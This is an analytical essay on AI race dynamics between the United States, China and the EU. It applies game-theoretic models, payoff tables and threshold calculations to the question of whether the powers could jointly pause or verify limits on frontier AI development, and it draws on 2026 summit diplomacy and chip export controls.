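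Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making a separate European product. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It could work well for safety tests, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe doesn't need to test it again for Japan. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that reducing frontier AI risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and that EU requirements could shape practice only if the EU specifies them early enough. A company that has already trained a model won't want to repeat an expensive training run for one market.

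This option requires the smallest sacrifice from the EU, although some companies may release products later in Europe or leave out features. But its effect is weak because, like the American state laws, the AI Act doesn't limit the pace of development. Other governments can also change their minds about copying the rules, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI law with a weaker one.

### Alliances

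Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the European democracies should help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They could also threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later they could demand the means to disable American data centres, for use if Washington broke the deal. Forethought advises them against developing frontier AI themselves because catching up would be very hard.

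The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of this plan. Carrying it out would put American military protection at risk and strengthen a government that many Europeans distrust. Forethought acknowledges that the idea is far outside mainstream politics. EU countries would also have to stay united while Washington offered some of them better terms than others.

### Can Europe rely on someone else's AI?

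Amadori and colleagues use the term "middle powers" for countries that can neither compete in the race nor stop it alone. They assume that AI will eventually automate the main work of AI research, so whoever has the best system will also improve it fastest. They expect that without international coordination, one superpower will achieve lasting dominance, a superpower that is falling behind will attack before it is too late, or humanity will lose control of AI.

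A middle power may then ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a choice Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The ally has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect the middle power's independence. Suppose the first has a probability of 70%, and each of the others has a probability of 80% if everything before it has gone well. The wager then pays off only

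0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 36%

of the time. The probabilities are made up, but they show how four fairly good chances can combine into a bad bet.

The wager looks better if no one gains overwhelming power. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence but used its money and energy resources to negotiate privileged access to American AI, and which it calls a valued partner rather than a vassal. The example is reassuring only while the United States needs what its partners offer, and Amadori and colleagues worry about what happens when it no longer does.

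The same group proposes a way to avoid the wager. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, even if the superpowers don't cooperate at first. The EU would be a valuable member because of ASML. But an effective agreement would need the measures that place the greatest burden on the countries using them, and a government that joined early would bear that burden before it knew whether enough others would follow.

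Späth is much less gloomy. The models he considers good enough for most states can already help with logistics, industrial automation and much military work. Chatham House similarly distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. It thinks smaller countries are better placed in the other two. Von der Leyen's industrial strategy fits this view.

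But whether a model is good enough depends on what others have. A slightly older model may run a factory well and still miss a software flaw that an attacker's newer model finds. The supply of good open-weight models could also shrink if American measures against distillation work or Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 3* explores such a future, in which open models are far inferior and EU countries give up sovereignty to get access to better ones. Späth expects more capable systems to cost more to run, which would make access to compute more important even for countries that don't train models.

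Europe 2031 therefore proposes that Europe have 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, rather than the 5% the paper forecasts by default. It argues that foreign companies and governments would then hesitate to cut Europe off. That share would be about 56 GW, 35 GW more than in the default forecast. Jones Day's figure for tripling capacity implies about €8 billion per gigawatt, so the extra data centres would cost nearly €300 billion, about ten times as much as the gigafactory programme. AI data centres could cost far more per gigawatt because of their chips.

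Timing is another problem. Even if Europe had decided in 2026 to build the additional capacity, most of it would open only in 2030 or 2031. Much of it would probably belong to American companies, since Europe 2031 expects European sites to attract them. Hosting them would give Europe some bargaining power without making it a frontier developer.

Europe could catch up more cheaply if progress stalled. In one of five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, AI reaches technical limits, American investment dries up and a European company almost matches the leaders. The scenario assumes that progress levels off by late 2026, but the best models were still improving then.

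### How should a modeller include the EU?

Adding the EU as a third contestant would make almost no difference in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety depends on the rival most tempted to overtake. In the earlier example with China as the only rival, the United States could maintain a safety level of 0.97. With a lag of ten months, the low end of the estimate, the EU would lower that level only if its enmity towards the United States exceeded 0.86. With a lag of 14 months, no amount of enmity would lower it. Enmity above 0.86 is implausible for a bloc whose leaders say they can profit without building frontier AI.

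The EU fits better into an American-led side on limiting China's production of advanced chips, because Dutch export controls largely support American ones. It fits poorly on how carefully American companies develop AI, because the Commission can fine those companies and enforces the kind of binding rules that Washington has rejected.

The best default is therefore to treat the EU as an influence on the United States and China. ASML's exports affect how fast each country's compute grows. The AI Act slightly raises the chance of discovering careless development, at least for models sold in Europe. A modeller could represent both effects in the two-player game by Roussel and colleagues by changing the parameters, without adding a player.

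One useful variation would halve compute growth for both sides, to represent a European embargo or a credible threat of one. This variation deserves a low probability because an embargo would be costly for Europe. The EU should become a third player only if a European company came within about seven months of the frontier, or if European developers controlled roughly as much compute as Chinese developers do now.

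## Could the United States and China restrain themselves together?

Whether the United States and China could slow down together depends on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each would race anyway, although both would be better off if neither did. In a *trust dilemma*, each would hold back too, but fears being the only one to do so.

### From one game to the other

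*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, shows how a single race can take either form. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between careful and fast development of AGI, where fast development means spending less on reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets B, mostly from using the winner's technology. If both choose the same speed, each wins half the time. A careful country with a fast rival wins with a lower probability, x. If either country chooses fast development, both lose an amount, c, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or an AI system that nobody controls.

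Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that races alone wins 75% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c. Its careful rival's expected payoff is 4 − c. The tables below list the American payoff first.

| Small added danger (c = 1) | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| US careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US fast | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

| Larger added danger (c = 3) | China careful | China fast |
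|---|---|---|
| US careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US fast | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

When c is 1, each country gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. When c is 3, racing against a careful rival lowers a country's payoff from 6 to 5, so neither has a reason to break a joint promise to be careful. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so two countries that distrust each other can end up with 3 each.

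The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, which is 2 in the example. Better evidence of danger would raise c. Sharing the benefits of AGI would bring A and B closer together, and cheaper safety work would bring x closer to 0.5. Each of these changes could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

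The payoffs also determine how much trust each side needs. A country should hold back if the probability that its rival does the same exceeds the gain from racing alone divided by c. This threshold is 2/3 when c is 3 and 1/3 when c is 6.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington believed that c was 1 and Beijing believed it was 3, the United States would race, and China, expecting this, would race too. So one government that plays down the danger is enough to prevent joint restraint. This is a serious obstacle if, as their statements suggest, Chinese leaders worry more about losing control of AI than the Trump administration does.

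The model also assumes that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. With c at 3, if a second racer added more than 2 to the shared harm, each country would do best to hold back, regardless of what its rival did.

### When the race lasts many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. In this race, each country can punish the other's cheating by permanently returning to fast development.

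When c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and that ordinary AI earns the same at either speed. A country that cheats expects a payoff of 7 if AGI arrives in that round, and 5 from the open race that follows if it does not. That averages 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than the 6 it gets from continued restraint. If the chance of AGI in each round were 60%, cheating would average 6.2. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

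The calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within one round. A country that was never caught could expect 7. Restraint also fails if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides would cheat in it whatever happened before. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

### Sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) is less hopeful about long races. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated interaction and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse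 or AI systems with harmful goals.

Repeated rounds make mutual restraint easier in one RAND paper and harder in the other, probably because the papers differ in what players can do to each other between rounds. Abraham and colleagues let players only speed up. If players can also attack, a long race gives each side more chances to strike and more reason to fear being struck.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could instead keep the peace. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state tries to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. In Root's account, countries carry out sabotage, whereas deterrence works only if they never have to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible.

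American chip controls have a similar but milder purpose, since they slow a rival at some cost to American companies. China has kept trying to catch up despite them.

### If nobody builds it

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from the premise, shared by many supporters of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. A system strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

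In Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. The percentage isn't an estimate, but it illustrates their claim that verification doesn't have to be close to perfect when both sides strongly prefer restraint.

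A government that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. By the same reasoning, they should stop if they could get their estimate of the chance that China will build it below 10%.

All these works allow for cooperation when the shared danger is large enough. They differ mainly in how large they assume that danger is compared with the prize for coming first. The RAND papers start with a danger too small to prevent racing and then increase it, while Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in the prize must also believe in a large danger.

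The two papers also define restraint differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive whatever the two countries do, so one of them loses the race even if both are careful. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that neither side builds superintelligence. A state that trusts its rival to abstain doesn't have to worry about coming second, so it only has to compare the value of winning with the risk of disaster. If a disaster would be four times as bad as a win would be good, the state should hold back once the chance of disaster exceeds 20%. Fear of losing affects only how much it has to trust its rival.

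The RAND assumption that someone will build superintelligence excludes the outcome a treaty would be meant to achieve, though it seems more plausible because many people find that outcome hard to imagine. A modeller should try versions with and without the assumption, because a temporary slowdown and a lasting ban give each side different reasons to cheat.

### Three summits in one year

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May summit led to a Board of Trade, and that the first two meetings produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks and to extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027.

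The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held formal AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. During Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

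No clear public evidence shows that the November round took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen eight days later was not a round of that dialogue. At that point, according to The Straits Times, the two sides had still only agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, and its scope and operation were unclear.

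The most concrete result from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. The governments would have to decide, for example, which actions are "major" and whether an officer approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as enough human involvement.

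Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that this appeared in both a White House statement and an official Chinese summary. Both agreements restrict how the armed forces use AI, but not how fast the two countries develop it.

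Bessent made the same distinction. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, says that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the day after the summit but repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. He was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

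The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. Beijing had threatened to respond, but its account of the meeting covered AI safety and did not mention chips, and both leaders stayed friendly in public. They can evidently talk about safety while the technology dispute gets worse. There is no sign that Washington offered to relax the rule in return for Chinese restraint, although it could still change the details. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, nine days after the trade truce is due to end.

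Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, says Chinese officials need to negotiate "night and day" before then to stop further export controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On AI safety, the meeting could more realistically produce rules for the incident channel than any limit on development.

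### Which game are they playing?

The two countries' reasons for racing are better evidence of which game they are in than the racing itself, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in a trust dilemma too. A government in a trust dilemma would say it was willing to slow down if it could be sure its rival had done the same, and would look for ways to check. Neither government has publicly offered to limit training on those terms.

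Trump's statements suggest a third possibility, which game theorists call *deadlock*. A country in deadlock prefers the race even to joint restraint. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1, a disaster −2 and a world without superintelligence 0. If the chance of disaster is 10% and the United States would otherwise win 80% of the time, it can expect

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 × 2 = 0.34

from the race, which is better than 0. China can expect −0.74, so it would rather call the race off. If a disaster counted as −10, both would prefer to stop. A confident leader that isn't very worried about disaster may therefore refuse a deal even if it could verify every part of it.

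### Why Beijing distrusts a slowdown

By this logic, China should want a slowdown more than the United States does, but its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for one as fearmongering.

One good reason for suspicion is that Amodei's company, Anthropic, also wants tighter chip controls and stronger measures against distillation. Together with a slowdown, these would preserve the American lead. If both countries stopped improving their models for a year, China would still be about seven months behind when they started again. Meanwhile, American companies would have kept buying most of the world's new AI chips, so they could restart with an even larger advantage in compute.

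This is a stronger objection to the chip controls than to the slowdown, because the controls would also hold China back in a race. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a developer with more chips could pull away much faster in a race than during a pause. A Chinese leader who expected this should want a slowdown even on imperfect terms. Beijing's reaction therefore suggests that it doesn't expect such a speed-up soon, or doesn't believe that American companies would really stop.

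The United States could make a slowdown more attractive to China by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager modelled a deal based on sharing knowledge. Trump seems unwilling to do that, but the United States could offer chips instead. The H200 would be a weak offer, since Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them. Newer chips or access to data centres abroad would be worth more to China, but many members of both parties in Congress want tighter limits. Chips would also help China catch up if the deal broke down, so the United States would probably insist on inspections before delivering many of them.

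### What would verification require?

Each side would need to know where the other's large data centres are, what their chips are being used for and whether any chips are missing from the count. It would also need to find out quickly, because an inspector who comes once a year could arrive after a three-month training run has finished.

Inspections also create a conflict between transparency and security, an idea that *The Manhattan Trap* takes from arms control research. They must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise without exposing its military secrets. This is easiest when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very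 largest data centres and could be kept apart from computers that the armed forces use.

That separation is hard to find in 2026. The companies that want to build superintelligence also sell their models to businesses and to the Pentagon, and a training run for next year's commercial product could also be a step towards superintelligence. Negotiators would need a limit that applied to all large training runs, such as a cap on compute, and many customers would notice its effects. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

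Satellite images are the most useful tool now available for verifying a treaty, but they can't show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Counting chips is even less reliable. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than SpaceX has at Colossus 2. A treaty based on today's chip counts couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of that size.

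The new American chip rule may improve the records. National Law Review explains that exporters will have to document how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own those customers. But the American government collects these records to restrict China. In a joint agreement, China would want similar information about American companies.

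| What each side would need to know | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, intelligence services | A shared list that inspectors could check |
| What the chips are doing | Companies' own records | Access for inspectors, or chips that report how they are used |
| Who controls the chips | American export licences and customer checks | Chinese records open to outsiders, a reliable count of smuggled chips |
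| How dangerous new models are | Company tests, outside evaluators at some American developers, Chinese security assessments | Tests whose results both governments accept |
| Whether a serious accident has happened | An incident channel agreed in principle | A definition of an incident, proof that the channel works |

Algorithms are a harder problem because researchers can improve them without building anything visible to satellites. Whistleblowers and outside auditors could help, but the auditors American companies are hiring under the White House accord work for those companies and have no duty to report to Beijing.

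Imperfect verification can still be useful. When c is 3 in the RAND model, the two countries face a trust dilemma, and an agreement that raised each side's confidence in the other from 50% to 70% would make restraint the better choice. When c is 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single choice each would gain by racing even if it were certain of the other's restraint. Governments would then also need penalties for cheating or a different view of the danger.

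## What does a race model predict when these figures are put into it?

With the starting values suggested above for the United States and China, the model by Roussel and colleagues predicts that both will race. Two very different ways of measuring the American lead give the same result. But the prediction depends on guesses about what leaders believe, and if Chinese leaders were somewhat more worried, the race could become a trust dilemma.

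The model comes from a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between pausing (taking full precautions, s = 1) and racing (s = 0.85). If a racing state wins, its AI system has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster, whichever state caused it.

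### The formulas

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues used this formula, with σ equal to 1/m. σ measures how much luck decides who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its position by 1 − s, or 0.15 on the same scale as Δ.

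Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state will join a pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1.

It will pause alone, against a racing rival, if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1.

Applying both formulas to both states gives four thresholds for C, which lead to four possible outcomes:

- Both race.
- Both pause.
- There is a trust problem (a trust dilemma).
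- The leader pauses while the laggard races.

### A worked example

Suppose W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so B = 1.5. Losing is then worth 0, and C = 1 means that a disaster is worse than losing by the same amount that losing is worse than winning. The table gives the lowest C at which each state pauses.

| Δ | Leader's chance of winning | Leader joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard joins a pause | Laggard pauses alone |
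|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any C | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the states are level, both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they have a trust problem. With a lead of 0.1, the trust problem shrinks to the range from 2.8 to 4.3, because above 4.3 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too. With a lead of 0.2, the trust problem disappears. Both states race if C is below 1.4, only the leader pauses if it is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if it is above 3.6.

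A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause because it gains little by racing. At Δ = 0.2, racing against a pausing laggard would raise the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 97%. Racing alone would raise the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%. A side that races and wins has a 15% risk of causing a disaster, so the total risk would be almost 15% if only the leader raced and under 6% if only the laggard did.

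The race game played by volunteers weakly supports this pattern, since people who were behind chose Unsafe more often. But Fernández Domingos and Han also found that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves are faster.

### What moves the thresholds?

The next table gives two limits for each case. Both states race below the first limit and pause above the second. Between the two limits, either the states face a trust problem or the leader pauses alone.

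| Δ | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Outcome between the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 0.8 and 2.2 | Trust problem |
| 0.1 | 2.8 and 4.3 | 1.7 and 2.7 | 1.2 and 1.4 | Trust problem |
| 0.2 | 1.4 and 3.6 | 0.6 and 2.2 | 0.7 and 1.6 | Leader pauses alone |

Pausing becomes easier if second place is worth more or luck matters more. Doubling σ lowers the upper limit most, especially when the states are level, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

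The risk from racing matters even more than W or σ. In the published formulas, 0.15 is both the chance of disaster and the speed gained by racing, although the two need not be equal. If the speed gain stays at 0.15 and the states are level, a 5% risk raises the two limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 6.8 and 32. A 30% risk lowers them to 0.3 and 3.1, or changes them to 0.6 and 21 if the speed gain also doubles to 0.30, as the published formulas require. A more dangerous race could therefore make a lone pause either much easier or much harder, depending on how much speed is gained by taking the extra risk.

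### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a number between figures from surveys of researchers, and did not calculate it from them. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10% chance. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

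If about half the researchers or fewer gave a chance of at least 10%, the median answer was around 10% or lower, so 15% is on the high side for such disasters. A bigger problem is that the model assumes no risk after a pause, so it attributes the entire 15% to racing when it should use only the difference in risk between racing and pausing. If careful development still had a 5% chance of disaster, racing would add only ten percentage points.

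The risk also depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A modeller should therefore try a range of values for the racing risk, and 5% to 30% is reasonable.

### A pause in which nobody builds anything

Even when both states pause in this model, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. A pause here therefore means careful development, which is easier for the leading state to accept than the moratorium in the paper's title. A state with an 88% chance of winning loses very little by agreeing to such a pause.

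Suppose instead that a pausing state builds nothing, that a lone racer is certain to win, and that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state. With W = 1, breaking a joint ban pays only if

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5,

which means C < 2.3, however large the lead. Above that value the two states have a trust problem, and no C is high enough to end it. If the rival races, the chance of disaster is 15% whether or not a state joins in, so C has no effect on its choice. It might as well try to win.

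*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result in a model where states choose when to deploy AGI. The same loss from a disaster appears in both states' payoffs and drops out when they decide whether to wait, which the paper calls the cancellation effect. A larger loss therefore doesn't stop a race already under way, and neither would a smaller accident that served as a warning. Sharing the prize would help, as would making a careless developer liable for the harm it caused.

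The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether a state's own caution lowers the total risk. It does if a careful leader can still win, as Roussel and colleagues assume. If caution means certain defeat, better evidence of danger won't persuade either side to stop alone. Lowering W makes restraint easier in both models, so it is a safer aim for policy than raising C.

### Turning months and chips into Δ

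No agreed rule converts a lag or a compute ratio into Δ. One possibility starts from the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's position. If this represents the time that full precautions would take, then

Δ = 0.15 × lead in months / delay in months.

With the seven-month lead and the 12-month delay used earlier, Δ is about 0.09. The delay is much harder to estimate than the lead. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) considered a rule that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. His group's modelling suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A two-month delay would give Δ = 0.53, but a waiting period falls far short of full precautions. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of that length gives Δ of 0.04 to 0.09.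 Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A five-year delay would give Δ below 0.02.

The modeller has to convert σ as well. If 0.15 represents 12 months, σ = 0.1 represents eight months, so luck could easily outweigh a seven-month lead.

The second conversion assumes that each state's chance of winning is proportional to its compute. In that case,

Δ = σ × ln(compute ratio).

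A sevenfold American advantage gives the United States a 7/8 chance of winning and Δ = 0.19. The ninefold advantage estimated in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives Δ = 0.22. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. Parrack suggests that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. If the chance of winning were proportional to research speed, Δ would be 0.06, close to the figure based on months.

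| Conversion, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 | Δ | Both race | Between the limits | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead, 12-month delay | 0.09 | C below 2.7 | Trust problem | C above 4.8 |
| Sevenfold compute | 0.19 | C below 1.5 | Leader pauses alone | C above 3.5 |

The advice depends on whether the modeller counts months or chips. If C is 3, a modeller who counts months would recommend diplomacy and verification, because both states would pause if they trusted each other. A modeller who counts chips would expect the United States to pause by itself and China to keep racing. The switch between these situations comes at a lead of about 11 months, within the forward-looking range of seven to 14 months.

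The months conversion is the better default because the measured lag already reflects both compute and spillover, while counting chips leaves out what a follower gains by copying. Counting chips becomes more useful if AI systems take over AI research and progress depends mostly on the number of chips.

### The American and Chinese values

The starting values were W = 0.8 and C = 0.4 for the United States, and W = 0.6 and C = 0.7 for China. The values can differ because each state decides according to its own beliefs. The calculation still assumes that each state can predict what the other will do.

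| Conversion and state | Joins a pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least | Starting value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, United States | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Months, China | 1.2 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Compute, United States | Any C | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Compute, China | 1.7 | 9.4 | 0.7 |

The United States and China both race under either conversion. In this model, the United States would join a pause and China would not, even though China has the higher C, because a pause preserves the American lead. Chinese officials could object to a real slowdown for the same reason.

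If China's C were 1.5, the top of its suggested range, the model would predict a trust problem under the months conversion but still a race under the compute conversion. Raising the American C to 2, to represent the people who asked for a slower pace, does not change the prediction under the months conversion, but under the compute conversion the model then predicts that the United States pauses alone.

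Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, taken literally, means W = 1, which implies less restraint than these starting values. Under the months conversion, the threshold for a joint pause then rises to 0.5, so the United States would refuse even a joint pause at C = 0.4. But with W = 0.8 and an 18-month lead, the top of Trump's estimate, the United States should pause alone if C is at least 0.5, only slightly above its starting value.

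Washington's beliefs about China matter more than any of this. In the months conversion, the United States needs a C of 3.6 to pause if China is racing, but only 0.2 if China is pausing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If that is right, American leaders could be racing because they have misjudged China. But China isn't pausing in the model's sense either, because its companies are still trying to catch up.

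### Does the prediction fit what governments do?

The two governments' behaviour in November fits the prediction of a race. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, while the United States was tightening its chip controls, Trump suggested in an interview that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A leader that wanted to preserve Δ while still earning money from exports would act this way.

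The fit is weak evidence for the model because a wide range of values is compatible with mutual racing, including values that create a trust problem.

The model leaves out milder forms of cooperation, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Shared tests could reduce the risk from racing without slowing anyone down much. The model has only two choices, full precautions or a race, so it can represent shared tests only as a lower risk. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety. They expect this option to be rational only under very specific conditions.

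### If the lead grows

In the model, states choose only once, so a leader can't race now and pause later. It might want to, given Parrack's estimate of research speed. If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, a seven-month lead would grow to almost 18 months within a year. The United States would then pause alone at a C of 0.5, compared with 3.6 today. China would join a pause only at a C of 1.8, up from 1.2.

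A leader that expects its lead to grow has a reason to delay a pause, while the laggard becomes harder to bring into one. The speed difference is probably an upper estimate, because it comes from comparing labs with equally capable models and China's lag has been fairly stable for years. Parrack also warns that the lead is worth little if China can steal or copy American models. He recommends slowing research now and using part of the American compute advantage for safety and security.

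### Companies as players

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States. These companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so Δ is near zero. If W between two of them is 0.6, each will join a pause if C is at least 0.6, but pause alone only if C is at least 4.9.

Anthropic's behaviour fits these numbers well. Its leaders seem to put C above 1, and they have called for a coordinated slowdown but have not stopped on their own. The company has promised to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, which Lifland estimates would delay the main milestones by two to four weeks if the company kept it in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

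Companies may also put a lower value on C than a government would. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a company that deploys AI systems nobody has properly checked keeps the profits but shares the risk with everyone else. If society's C is 2 and a company counts only a quarter of the harm, the company's C is 0.5, and it will race even if its competitors pause. Liability rules could raise the company's C. Without them, or a law that binds all American developers, the US government might be unable to carry out a pause it had promised China.

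### Adding the EU

The EU has a larger role here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins, because luck also affects the outcome. Extending the formula to three players, with a Chinese lag of seven months and a European lag of 14, gives the United States a 63% chance of winning, China 26% and the EU 11%. Using compute instead of months lowers the EU's chance to about 4%. Even that seems high for a bloc with only one developer anywhere near the frontier, so the conversion from months probably gives luck too much weight.

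If the EU did race and had W = 1, it would join a pause only if C were at least 3.6, compared with 2.8 for China at the same W. A third contestant would therefore make a general pause harder, as Roussel and colleagues expected. With W = 0.4, which fits the Commission's stated aims better, the EU would join if C were at least 0.8.

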